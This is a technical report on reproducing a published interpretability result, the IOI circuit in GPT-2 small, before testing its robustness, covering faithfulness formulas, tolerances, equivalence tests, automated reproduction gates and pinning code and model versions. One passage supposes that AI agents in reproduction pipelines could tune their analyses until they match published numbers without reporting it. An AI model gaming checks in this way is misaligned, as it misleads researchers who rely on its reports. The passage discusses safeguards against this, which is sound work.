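# Reproducing a published interpretability result from its released code before testing its robustness

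## Why the published number comes first

Interpretability research tries to explain which components of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. Much of the evidence is numerical. Researchers disable some components, measure how far the output changes, and report a score. Other researchers then test the explanation by changing the prompts, the model or the way the score is calculated. If they get a lower score, the explanation may be fragile, but the lower score supports that conclusion only if their setup returned the published score before they changed anything. This first step, running the released code and data to obtain the published number, is called reproduction.

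### The IOI circuit

A well-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI), and its prompts come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

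A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a raw score, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, a logit difference of d makes the correct name e^d times as probable as the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, since much of the remaining probability went to words that are neither name.

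GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and its activation is the list of numbers it outputs on a given prompt. To find out what a head contributes, researchers use ablation, which means replacing the head's activation with another value and observing the model's output. In activation patching, the replacement comes from the model's run on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero, the simplest replacement, is arbitrary and gave noisy results in this case. They replaced each head's activation with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". This average keeps the grammar that the sentences share but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

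The team worked backwards from the output, using a finer kind of patching that alters only chosen paths between components, and found a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they say carries out the behaviour. It has 26 heads, although the abstract on the conference page of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number as 28. One group of heads detects that "John" has already occurred, a second steers later heads away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name to the output. There are also backup heads, which start copying names only when the usual copying heads are disabled. When the team ablated all the usual copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by just 5%.

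Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit preserves when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and found that the mean logit difference changed by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, or 13%, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Other papers use other formulas. Because Wang and colleagues' score is based on an average, a circuit can score well without making the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, describes a circuit that reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding 63 more combinations of head and position raised this to 75.1%.

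The argument below applies to the scores used for probes and sparse autoencoders as well as those used for circuits. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether they carry information about some concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness tests

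To reproduce the IOI result, a tester runs the unmodified code that Wang and colleagues released, on the same model and prompts, and checks whether the gap between model and circuit is 0.46. The published figure is the reference value, and this run is the baseline.

Replication tests the same claim with newly written code, new data or another model. Someone might reimplement the mean ablation from the paper's description, or look for the circuit in a larger model. Wang and colleagues began to do this with GPT-2 medium. They again found a small set of heads that directly influence the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. This finding is evidence about how far the explanation extends, but it can't be used to check whether 87% is the right figure for GPT-2 small.

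A robustness test makes one deliberate change, called a perturbation, to the original analysis. The tester might reword the prompts, replace the logit difference with a probability, or ablate single connections instead of whole heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that such choices matter a good deal for this circuit and others.

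The field has not settled on what "replication" and "reproduction" mean. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses "replication" for the exact rerun and "reproduction" for the study under varied conditions. This report uses the two terms the other way around.

Even a light check of the baseline requires knowing what the published number measures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks inside GPT-2 small for signs that it is about to fail at IOI, and first reports the model's accuracy as 79.7%, against an expected value of roughly 80%. The gap between this and the earlier 99.3% doesn't indicate a failed reproduction, because the two figures measure different things. The 99.3% is how often the model scores the right name above the one other name in the sentence, while the newer figure is how often it produces the expected token, which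 is harder because the right name must also outscore every other word. Neither figure can therefore serve as a reference value for the other.

### The arithmetic of a changed result

Let R be the reference value, B the result of the baseline run, and P the result after the perturbation. Then

P − R = (P − B) + (B − R)

The two terms on the right of the identity have different causes. P and B come from the same setup and differ by the perturbation, so a tester can attribute P − B to the perturbation. The difference B − R arose before the tester perturbed anything.

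Suppose R is 0.87, as in the IOI paper. In this example, a tester runs the released code unchanged and gets B = 0.65, then rewords the prompts and gets P = 0.62 (both values are invented). Rewording lowered the score by only 0.03. The other 0.22 was already missing, perhaps because a software library has changed since publication or because the paper contains a mistake. The tester has learned very little about prompts but has found a problem with either the setup or the published figure. With only R and P, the tester would have seen a drop of 0.25 and probably written that the explanation does not survive a change of wording.

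Skipping the baseline run can also hide real fragility, as well as suggest fragility that isn't there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that R = 0.87, B = 0.97 and P = 0.86. The perturbed result is only 0.01 below the published value, so the perturbation appears to have almost no effect. But it is 0.11 below the baseline run, and a tester without that run would miss most of the drop because the baseline came out 0.10 above the published value.

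A real set of three numbers appears in the IOI paper itself. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the circuit works by spotting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. In the table that reports the outcome they measured the ordinary prompts again, alongside the altered ones:

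| Quantity | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|
| Figure given in the text for ordinary prompts (R) | 3.56 |
| Ordinary prompts, measured again (B) | 3.55 |
| Prompts with the indirect object repeated (P) | 1.23 |

The total change is −2.33, of which −2.32 comes from the perturbation and −0.01 from the difference between the two baseline figures, which a fresh sample of prompts would be enough to produce. The model now ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. As a control, the team inserted a sentence that repeated the subject. The logit difference then rose slightly, to 3.64, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the drop. This test measured the full model's behaviour, not the circuit's faithfulness score, but the same reasoning applies. Because B almost equals R, the source of the change is clear.

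When B and R are far apart, P − B (0.03 here) still measures the perturbation's effect, but only in the tester's setup. The original setup and the tester's can each run with or without the perturbation, which makes four possible numbers. R, B and P are three of them. The fourth, from the original setup with the perturbation, is the one that bears on the published claim, and no one has measured it. P − B can stand in for the missing comparison with R only if the perturbation has the same effect in both setups. The larger the gap between B and R, the less reason there is to assume so, because the tester may be measuring a different system.

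This can easily happen with the IOI circuit. Suppose a tester computes the mean ablation over ordinary IOI prompts instead of prompts with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats one name, so the average activation still carries the information that a name is repeated, which the ablation should remove. Wang and colleagues chose the three-name prompts for this reason. The tester's faithfulness score would come from a weaker intervention than theirs, and so would every perturbed score computed after it.

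Something similar seems to have happened outside interpretability, in work on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) re-examines a method that further trains a pretrained encoder (a network that turns recordings into features). With its default settings, the released code scored within 2.05 points of a control whose encoder had random weights, as expected if the code never loads the pretrained encoder and adapts a random one instead. Even an otherwise careful robustness test using those defaults could have had no bearing on the published method. A second run of the same code with the same random seed also gave different results, with one of its three scores changing by 3.19 points, so a small P − B may only reflect variation between identical runs.

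For these reasons, robustness tests start only after the baseline run matches the reference value, a rule called the reproduction gate. The run matches if its result differs from the reference value by no more than a tolerance that the tester sets before the run.

### Two explanations of one network

Lan and colleagues begin their argument for better checking with a dispute over a much smaller network than GPT-2. The network combines permutations. In the most disputed version, it receives two of the 120 ways of reordering five items and has to output the reordering that results from applying one after the other.

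Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and reads the answer off the product. As part of their evidence, they reported how much of the network's weights these matrices account for, including 99.91% of the variance in the input embeddings in one case. Stander, Yu and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), trained networks in what they describe as an identical setup. They concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all those that send item 1 to position 5, and that the network combines the class memberships to find the answer. They judged most of the earlier evidence to be equally consistent with cosets. They could not replicate the rest, including the evidence that the hidden layer multiplies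 matrices, except in a trivial one-dimensional case.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that all the networks they examined had both the property that Chughtai's team had noticed and the one that Stander's team had. Each team had described individual neurons correctly but lacked a full picture of how the neurons combine. Lan and colleagues blamed the impasse on inconsistent methods, which made the two papers' findings impossible to compare even though both were partly right. The training setup was the same, so the inconsistency must lie mainly in the analysis. One team measured how well matrices account for the weights, the other how nearly constant a neuron's input is within a coset, and a high score on either measure does not count against the other explanation. Wu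 and colleagues made the explanations comparable by converting them into guaranteed lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation by itself never yielded a bound above zero. Their own combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them but left about half the networks unexplained.

A reproduction gate would not have settled the dispute by itself, since both sides' main observations were sound and they disagreed over what those observations implied. It would have helped with the part that Stander's team could not replicate. A failed replication can mean that the effect is absent or that the new analysis differs from the old one in some unnoticed way, and the direct way to tell which is to run the earlier team's analysis on that team's networks. Stander and colleagues write that it took extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations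 diverged.

Lan and colleagues propose a reviewing system that continues after publication. It centers on a shared platform where researchers post material that rarely appears in papers, such as reruns, negative results, partial results and criticisms of a single plot. They cite an online comment in which a researcher retested the IOI circuit by a stricter method and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. Practices that prove useful on the platform would become written guidelines for auditors, and software would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Their position paper acknowledges that the platform depends on users they have not yet recruited.

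In an imagined audit, a hospital relies on a study of which components lead a model to flag a possible heart attack. The auditors first record the exact model, code, random seeds and evaluation data. Next they reproduce the headline plots on a small scale, with fresh seeds and equivalent prompts (a looser check than an exact rerun), and get similar effect sizes. Then they replace the study's metric, the probability of the label "urgent", with a logit difference, and find that several components that had looked important have a negligible or even negative effect. Because they had already reproduced the plots under the old metric, they can attribute the different results to the change of metric.

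## Choosing the value to match and the tolerance

The auditors in the hospital example went ahead because their effect sizes looked similar to the published ones. "Similar" is a vague standard, especially for someone who has already seen the result. To apply a reproduction gate, a tester has to decide before the run which number to match, which formula produced it, and how far the baseline run may differ from it.

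### Sources of a reference value

A paper and its repository often contain the same result in several forms. The table ranks them by how useful they are as targets.

| Reference value | Precision | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Result file shipped with the code | Usually every digit | The tester's setup computes what the authors' setup computed |
| Number printed in a table or in the text | Two to four digits | The code returns the published result, up to rounding |
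| Value read off a plot | Depends on the axis and the image | The code roughly returns the published result |
| Output of the unmodified code | Every digit | A rewritten or relocated version agrees with the released code |

A released result file is the first choice for the value to match because the rounded numbers in a paper can hide small errors. Suppose the file gives a faithfulness of 0.8708 and the baseline run gives 0.8741. Both round to 0.87, so a tester who looked only at the printed number would miss the discrepancy. The authors may have made their table from a different file, so it also helps to round the file's values and compare them with the paper's. If they disagree, the file may come from an earlier version of the experiment, or the paper may contain a typo.

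The tester also needs to check that the script computes the value instead of reading it from the file, since a copied value will always match. The reproduction procedure in *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes a tool layer for language-model agents in genome writing, recomputes two reported correlations and compares each with a metrics file in the repository. Two secondary metrics need data that the repository lacks, so the procedure prints their stored values and labels them as frozen.

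A paper can print conflicting values for the same quantity. Wang and colleagues, for example, give their baseline as both 3.56 and 3.55. Allowing for rounding, 3.56 covers 3.555 to 3.565 and 3.55 covers 3.545 to 3.555, so practically no baseline run could match both. The 3.56 figure is the better target, because it comes with a stated sample size and the faithfulness calculation uses it.

A ratio is a weaker target than the two numbers it is computed from. A model score of 1.78 and a circuit score of 1.55 also give 0.87, but both are half the IOI values and would point to a serious fault in the setup. A tester can rule this out by matching the model's score of 3.56 and the circuit's shortfall of 0.46 separately. This also restricts the ratio to between about 0.869 and 0.872, allowing for rounding in those two numbers, whereas a printed 87% allows anything from 0.865 to 0.875.

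Some results appear only in plots. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, build circuits from individual neurons instead of attention heads and plot faithfulness against circuit size. In the text they describe about 200 neurons as enough for near-perfect faithfulness, so a tester who wants a number has to read it off the curve. If the vertical axis runs from 0 to 1 over 300 pixels, a three-pixel mistake changes the reading by 0.01. The tolerance has to include this reading error. It is usually better to look in the repository for the data behind the plot, or to ask the authors for it.

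When none of these exists, the tester can run the unmodified code and record its output. Getting the same number from a second run shows only that the code is repeatable. If the tester then moves the analysis to another library, a match with the recorded output shows that the move did not change the result. Such a match doesn't show whether the published number was right, so testers should report it separately.

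### Matching the formula

A baseline run can also miss the reference value because the tester computed a different quantity with the same name. Faithfulness scores are especially prone to this. Let m(M) be the score of the full model, m(C) the score of the circuit with everything else ablated, and m(0) the score with everything ablated. Two common formulas for faithfulness are the plain ratio

m(C) / m(M)

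and the normalised ratio

(m(C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

The plain ratio is the circuit's score divided by the model's score. The normalised ratio first subtracts the fully ablated model's score from both, so an empty circuit scores 0 and a circuit that does as well as the model scores 1.

In the IOI paper, m(M) is 3.56 and the circuit falls short by 0.46, so m(C) is 3.10, a figure Wang and colleagues do not print. The plain ratio is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. Suppose, for illustration, that m(0) is −1. The normalised ratio is then 4.10/4.56, or 0.90, for the same circuit, model and prompts, because the 0.46 shortfall is now measured against 4.56 instead of 3.56. If m(0) were +1, the normalised ratio would be 0.82.

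With Wang and colleagues' own ablation, m(0) should be close to 0 because averages over prompts with unrelated names don't favor either name, so the two formulas would give nearly the same result. A tester could implement the wrong one and still pass the gate on IOI, and the error would become significant only on another task or with another ablation.

A paper doesn't always use the same faithfulness formula as the work it cites. Arora and colleagues use the normalised ratio and cite the IOI paper, by Wang and colleagues, as one of the examples they follow in evaluating circuits. But the IOI paper defines faithfulness as the gap |m(M) − m(C)|, for which lower is better. It reports a faithfulness of 0.1 for a smaller, naive version of its circuit. This is a gap in logit difference, and it means that the circuit keeps about 97% of the model's score, but a reader who took it for a ratio would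 think the circuit nearly useless.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether you average before or after taking the distance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) also treats faithfulness as a distance between scores, but takes the distance on each example before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel as they do in Wang and colleagues' version. For the IOI circuit, the average absolute difference per prompt must be at least 0.46 and could be much larger.

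Ratios raise the same issue. Miller and colleagues write the recovered logit difference as a percentage for a single input. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 1.5 and 4. The circuit recovers 115% of the model's logit difference if we average the two ratios, but 92% if we divide the circuit's average by the model's.

Other papers depart further from the IOI definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the model's across every possible token, not just two names. A perfect circuit scores 0. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a normalised ratio but leaves the model's earliest layers intact. These are the embedding and layer 0 in Pythia models (the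 study it follows also left layer 1 intact) and layers 0 to 2 in Gemma 2. A tester who used the right formula but ablated those layers would get a different number. One circuit in that paper scores 3.48, so a result above 1 is not necessarily a bug.

A score depends on both its formula and the ablation used with it. Miller and colleagues list six choices that specify an ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to alter components or the connections between them, what replacement value to use, which token positions to alter, whether to remove the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same set of choices. The most reliable guide to a paper's choices is the evaluation function in its released code. Computing the score by hand from the raw logits for one or two prompts is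 a quick way to confirm that the function does what the paper describes.

### Tolerances for deterministic results

If the code fixes its prompts and random seed and always returns the same value, the baseline result should differ from a printed reference value only by rounding. A printed 0.87 could be anything from 0.865 to 0.875 before rounding, so the run matches if its unrounded result falls in that interval. If the reference value comes from a result file, the tolerance can be far smaller, perhaps one part in a million, which still allows for small arithmetic differences between machines.

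Percentage tolerances are common but often too loose for this purpose. A 5% tolerance around 0.87 covers about 0.83 to 0.91, and a 15% tolerance covers 0.74 to 1.00. Since 0.90 falls within both ranges, a tester who used the normalised ratio by mistake would not find out from either check. The invented baseline of 0.97 from the earlier example would also pass at 15%.

The tolerance should also be small compared with the effects that the tester plans to look for. If a drop of 0.05 would count as a sign of fragility, a setup that may already be off by 0.04 isn't good enough. Some quantities should match exactly. A rerun of the IOI analysis should have 15 templates and 26 heads in the circuit. With any other count, the tester is running a different analysis, even if the score is close.

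### Tolerances for results that vary

The rounding rule is too strict when the code draws new random prompts on each run. The published IOI figures give a rough estimate of how much the mean logit difference varies between runs. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name the higher logit on 0.7% of prompts. If logit differences follow a normal distribution, zero is about 2.46 standard deviations below the mean of 3.56, so the standard deviation is near 1.45. The standard error of a mean over n independent prompts is 1.45/√n, or about 0.005 for 100,000 prompts and 0.065 for 500. If the true mean is 3.56, a perfect setup with 500 new prompts would give a mean between 3.555 and 3.565 only about 6% of the time.

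An equivalence test suits this case better. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would still count as a match. After the run, the tester computes the difference B − R and its standard error, which combines the standard errors of the two runs:

SE = √(SE_B² + SE_R²)

The run matches if the whole 90% confidence interval, (B − R) ± 1.645 × SE, lies between −Δ and +Δ. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that B is too low by Δ or more and the other to rule out that it is too high by Δ or more.

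Testers often call the result a match if a test finds no significant difference between B and R, which sounds similar but means something different. The invented cases below show the problem. In each, R is 0.870 with a standard error of 0.001, and the margin is 0.03.

| B (standard error) | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for B − R | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
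| 0.750 (0.080) | 0.13 | −0.25 to 0.01 | No significant difference | No match |
| 0.860 (0.008) | 0.21 | −0.023 to 0.003 | No significant difference | Match |
| 0.867 (0.001) | 0.03 | −0.005 to −0.001 | Significant difference | Match |

With B at 0.750, the baseline run has lost 0.12, but the difference isn't significant because the run is so noisy that it could hardly detect one. If a run passed whenever the difference wasn't significant, a tester could pass the gate by using fewer prompts. With B at 0.867, the difference is significant but too small to matter, so a tester would fail for having run a large sample. To pass an equivalence test, the tester has to show that the difference is small, so a noisy run fails.

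In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) found the same mistake in a cancer paper. The paper reported no statistically significant excess of other cancers in patients with a rare breast tumour and concluded that the tumour had no associated cancers, but the confidence intervals still allowed for an increased risk.

An equivalence test can pass only if the sample is large enough. With a margin of 0.1 around the IOI logit difference and 500 prompts, the confidence interval extends about 0.107 on each side of the estimate, so the run would fail even if B equalled R exactly. By the rough estimate above, a correct setup needs about 2,300 prompts to pass nine times in ten. Requiring several numbers to match makes passing less likely. If a correct setup has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has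 only a 12% chance of passing all of them. It therefore makes sense to require a match on only a few headline values and to use large samples for those.

If the authors report no standard error, the tester can estimate it from the spread of scores in the baseline run and the authors' sample size. This estimate covers variation between prompts but not between training seeds, which takes repeated training runs to measure. If the tester has the authors' exact prompts and per-prompt scores, it is better to compare the runs prompt by prompt, because the formula above assumes independent samples.

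### Two pipelines that enforce a gate

Two recent projects outside interpretability have built reproduction gates into automated checks of published research. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to run multiverse analyses of ten studies from a management journal, testing each study against many defensible combinations of analysis choices. The agents produced 1,755 estimates, but none could begin on a paper until it had passed a gate named G0.

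Before a run, one agent records the paper's headline estimates and where each appears, and a person reviews the list. A second agent then works out the study's design from the released code and re-implements the main analysis. Every coefficient must fall within 15% of its target, and quantities such as the sample size and the dates that define groups must match exactly. The second agent reports a verdict, but a separate orchestrating session compares the numbers with the targets and decides whether the paper passes.

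All ten papers passed, by a much wider margin than the rule required:

| Target | Papers | Largest deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Published tables | A, B, C, G, J | Estimates exact or within published rounding; one standard error in G off by 0.04% |
| Authors' own result log | D, H | D within 0.04%, with its linear estimates agreeing to seven significant digits; H exact at the printed decimals |
| Output of the authors' code on the shipped data | E, F, I | E within 0.0000005; F exact to four decimals; I within published rounding |

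The 15% tolerance allowed for differences caused by translating the code, since most of the original is in Stata, a commercial statistics program, and the agents wrote in Python or R. Gao and Xiao note that they never needed it. A tolerance of 0.1% would have passed the same ten papers and caught far smaller mistakes. Only Paper C departed from the stated rule, passing with a slightly different sample size although the agent's instructions asked for an exact match. Gao and Xiao attribute the difference to how the analysis handles missing values.

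Papers E, F and I came without result logs, so their targets were the numbers the authors' code produces on the shipped data. Matching these numbers is weaker evidence about the published estimates than matching a printed table. The two are easy to confuse, as when Gao and Xiao write that the check on Paper I recovered the published headline result exactly, although their own table of deviations lists that paper's target as code output.

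Paper C's published result had a p-value below 0.001, but the original analysis calculated standard errors at a finer geographic level than the one at which the treatment varied. When the agents used the coarser level, the p-value rose to 0.150. Because the agents had already matched the published coefficients to pass the gate, Gao and Xiao could attribute the increase to the new standard errors rather than to a fault in the translated code.

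Liu and colleagues worked on a larger scale and accepted looser matches. They took 20 papers based on SEER, a US cancer registry, and broke their 901 findings into 2,190 claims, most of them single numbers. An AI agent read each paper and the registry's documentation, then wrote and ran its own analysis. A language model extracted the recomputed value from the agent's report and judged whether the method suited the claim. Ordinary code then compared the numbers. A value with an error of up to 5% counted as reproduced, and one with an error between 5% and 10% counted as close. The code also accepted differences of up to half a unit in the last decimal place when the target specified its precision.

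The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%) and came close on another 76. The count depends heavily on the tolerance. Of the 1,695 quantitative claims, 1,299 were within 5% of the published value but only 976 were within 1%. In a paper on second cancers after colorectal cancer, 70 of 96 were within 5% but only 31 were within 1%. The default rule also applies the same percentage to very different kinds of quantities. One claim gives a mean age at diagnosis of 63 years, and any result from about 60 to 66 would be within 5%.

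A finding was tested for robustness only if the agent had reproduced every claim in it, which left 579 of the 901 findings. Six AI analysts then looked for defensible changes that might alter the conclusions. In the most structured version of this search, an agent reran the saved baseline and checked it against fixed criteria, then copied the code and changed a single choice. The analysts flagged 55 findings (9.5%) as open to a major change. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of these. In nine, the alternative analysis was less defensible than the original or only qualified the conclusion slightly. The tenth needed further review.

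Neither gate tests reproduction by running the original code. Gao and Xiao's agents rewrote the code in another language, and Liu and colleagues' agent started from the paper's text. A tester who runs released interpretability code has no translation error to allow for, so they can set a much tighter tolerance than either gate.

Explicit gates of this kind appear to be rare in interpretability. The nearest equivalent may be *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by executing its code. Its checklist covers whether someone could reconstruct an experiment from the plan and code without missing steps, and whether the demonstration specifies the inputs and settings needed to reproduce its results. It also compares against an evaluator that can read the repository but not run it, to isolate the failures that reading alone cannot detect. A gate would go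 further than these quality checks by holding back any robustness test until the headline number had matched.

### Papers that fail the gate

Requiring a result to be reproduced before testing its robustness may exclude the papers that most need testing. If unreliable results are also harder to reproduce, robustness tests will cover only the better part of the literature and make it look sounder than it is. This criticism applies to both pipelines. Gao and Xiao chose papers whose materials let them recompute the headline estimate, so their perfect pass rate is weak evidence about the journal as a whole. Liu and colleagues left out 322 findings, more than a third of the total. Among the findings they tested, 9.5% were open to a major change. Across all findings, that share would be 6% if none of the omitted ones were fragile and 42% if all of them were.

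But lowering the gate would not fill this gap, because a perturbed score from a setup that never matched does not test the published result. It's better to report each failure at the gate as a finding, along with its cause if the tester can establish one. Failures often have causes other than the quality of the research. Liu and colleagues classified the 420 claims that their agent failed to reproduce, and attributed 251 of the failures to problems with the data, mostly missing records, 48 to the agent itself, and 47 to papers that did not describe the analysis fully enough. A failed match therefore doesn't mark a paper as unreliable, though it does mean that nobody has yet tested its robustness. The tester can still publish a perturbation's effect as a finding about their own setup.

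### Adjusting the setup until it matches

The opposite worry is that testers will keep changing the setup until they get the right number. Suppose a tester tries ten wrong setups whose scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0.70 and 1.00. The chance that at least one score lands in the rounding interval for 0.87 is about 29%. A 5% tolerance raises that chance to about 97%. A match found this way is worse than a failure to match, because the tester will then trust a setup that contains an error, or several errors that cancel.

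A first run often fails for ordinary reasons, such as the wrong library version, so testers have to make corrections. The paper, the repository or the authors can supply a good reason for a correction, such as a stated version number. Bringing the score closer to 0.87 is not a good enough reason by itself. A log of every attempt lets readers judge how much searching the testers did.

Holding back some reference values also guards against matching the results by trial and error. A tester could first reproduce the IOI model's logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit's shortfall of 0.46, and only then compute the logit difference on prompts that repeat the indirect object, which should be 1.23. A setup adjusted until it matched the first two values would not necessarily match the third.

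Both pipelines give their agents access to the published results, so an agent could in principle tune its result to match. Gao and Xiao forbid the agent to alter the authors' package and leave the final decision to a separate session. Their matches are also close, and agreement to seven significant digits is very hard to reach by tuning. Liu and colleagues give no credit for an answer that the agent copied, or for a correct number from an unsuitable method. But their grader relies on the agent's report and does not inspect all of the code, so it could miss an adjustment that the agent didn't report. The 5% tolerance also makes it easier for the agent to find an adjustment that works.

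## Fixing the versions of code, models, data and hardware

A tester can justify changing a library version if the authors stated which one they used, but papers don't always give versions for everything that affects a result. An interpretability score depends on the released code, the libraries it imports, the model's weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, the prompts, the random seeds, the numerical precision and the GPU. Any of these can change after publication without causing an error. Pinning one means specifying its exact version or value so that later runs use the same one.

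| Layer | What can change unnoticed | Pin | What the pin leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | New commits on the main branch | Full commit hash | Uncommitted edits, files downloaded at run time |
| Python libraries | Newer releases at installation | Lockfile with file hashes | System libraries, GPU driver |
| System libraries | A rebuilt container image | Container digest | GPU driver, GPU |
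| Model weights | New files uploaded under the same name | Commit hash on the model hub | Changes made to the weights on loading |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary files, default options | Commit hash on the model hub | Options set by another library |
| Dataset and prompts | Corrected or deleted rows, newly drawn prompts | Saved prompt file and its hash | Batch size and order |
| Seeds | An extra random draw, a new generator | Seed values and library versions | Nondeterministic GPU operations |
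| Precision | A library's default | Explicit setting in the code | Order of additions |
| GPU | A different model from a cloud provider | Recorded GPU model and driver | Access to the same hardware |

### How Git identifies a version

Most researchers release code through Git, a version-control system that stores a project as a series of commits, each a snapshot of its files. Git names every stored object by its hash, a string of 40 hexadecimal digits normally computed from the object's contents with the SHA-1 algorithm. For a file, Git hashes the word "blob", a space, the file's length in bytes, a zero byte and the file's contents, in that order. A 12-byte file containing "hello world" and a line break gets the SHA-1 hash 3b18e512dba79e4c8300dd08aeb37f8e728b8dad on every computer.

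A directory's hash covers the names, permissions and hashes of everything inside it. A commit's hash covers the hash of the top-level directory, the hashes of the preceding commits, and the author, committer, dates and message. If someone changes one word of a prompt template, the file's hash changes, and so do the hashes of its directory, the commit and every later commit built on it. A commit hash can't be moved to different code, because that code would have a different hash.

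Git branches and tags are names that refer to commit hashes. A branch moves forward whenever someone adds a commit to it. A tag normally stays where its creator put it, but anyone with sufficient access to the repository can move it to a different commit. Since version 2.20, Git by default refuses to overwrite a tag that the user already has. Testers who copied the repository before and after a tag moved can therefore run different code and report the same tag.

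In March 2025, an attacker used movable tags to compromise tj-actions/changed-files, a small program that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their automated workflows. The attacker moved the tags for versions 1 to 45.0.7 to a single malicious commit, which printed passwords and access keys into the workflow logs. Repositories that referred to the program by tag ran the new code without any change to their own files, while those that named the full hash of an earlier commit kept running the old code. In research code, a tag is more likely to move for an innocent reason, such as an author adding a bug fix, but the tester's baseline would still change without warning.

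In 2017 researchers created two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker has to prepare both files in advance, since nobody knows a practical way to match the hash of an existing file. Git also checks for the known form of the attack and supports the stronger SHA-256. Shortened hashes are a more practical concern. Testers should record all 40 hexadecimal digits, because seven digits have only about 268 million possible values and an ordinary computer can produce another commit whose hash starts with the same seven.

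A commit hash does not cover uncommitted edits, so if a tester's working files differ from the commit, the hash identifies code that the tester did not run. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small language models and recorded the commit for every run and whether the working files differed from it. All 32 runs came from one commit, and none had uncommitted changes.

### Pinning a paper to its own code

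If a paper cites a fixed commit while it is still being revised, its statements may stop matching the code at that commit. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a protocol in which a model from one company audits research done by a model from another, with the reports stored as Git commits. An earlier draft of the paper cited a bare commit of the project's repository. An external review found that the draft had since changed and no longer described the code at that commit. Dong and Chen switched to a release tag, paper-v1.0.0, created at the source revision of the final PDF. They also stored the PDF beside its source and recorded the PDF's SHA-256 hash.

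A paper can't contain the hash of the commit that includes it, because adding the hash to the text would change the hash. Authors can cite a tag instead, since they can choose its name before they create the commit. But they can later move the tag to a different commit, so a tester who follows it should also record the hash of the commit it points to. GitHub lets repository owners publish immutable releases, whose tags they can't move afterwards.

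### Repositories that disappear

Owners can delete a repository or make it private, and even a full hash won't retrieve the code from there. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, addresses this with identifiers computed from the code itself. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, cite their code by GitHub address, by DOI, and by the identifier swh:1:dir:9a38c921b461cf9af72bc8f878d52da442fd39c1. The "dir" means that the identifier names a directory, and the digits at the end are the hash that Git would give the same directory. Anyone who finds a copy elsewhere can recompute the hash to confirm that the files match. A directory identifier doesn't cover the project's history, but Software Heritage also has identifiers for commits, marked "rev".

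A DOI is a registered name that leads to a record in an archive such as Zenodo. It is easier to cite than a hash, but it isn't computed from the files' contents, so readers rely on the archive to keep the files unchanged. Zenodo gives each version of a record its own DOI and the record as a whole another that always leads to the newest version, so a tester needs the DOI of the specific version.

Langezaal and colleagues, who were reproducing another team's paper, give only a GitHub address for that team's code. They had to fix an import error and swap two function arguments before the code ran. If the original team later makes the same fixes, readers who follow the address will find different code from what Langezaal and colleagues started with.

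Source-code archives aren't suited to model weights, which can take up many gigabytes. Hugging Face, whose Hub hosts most openly released models, can issue DOIs for models and datasets and restricts owners from deleting them afterwards. Keeping a private copy of the weights is also sensible where the licence allows it.

### Libraries and containers

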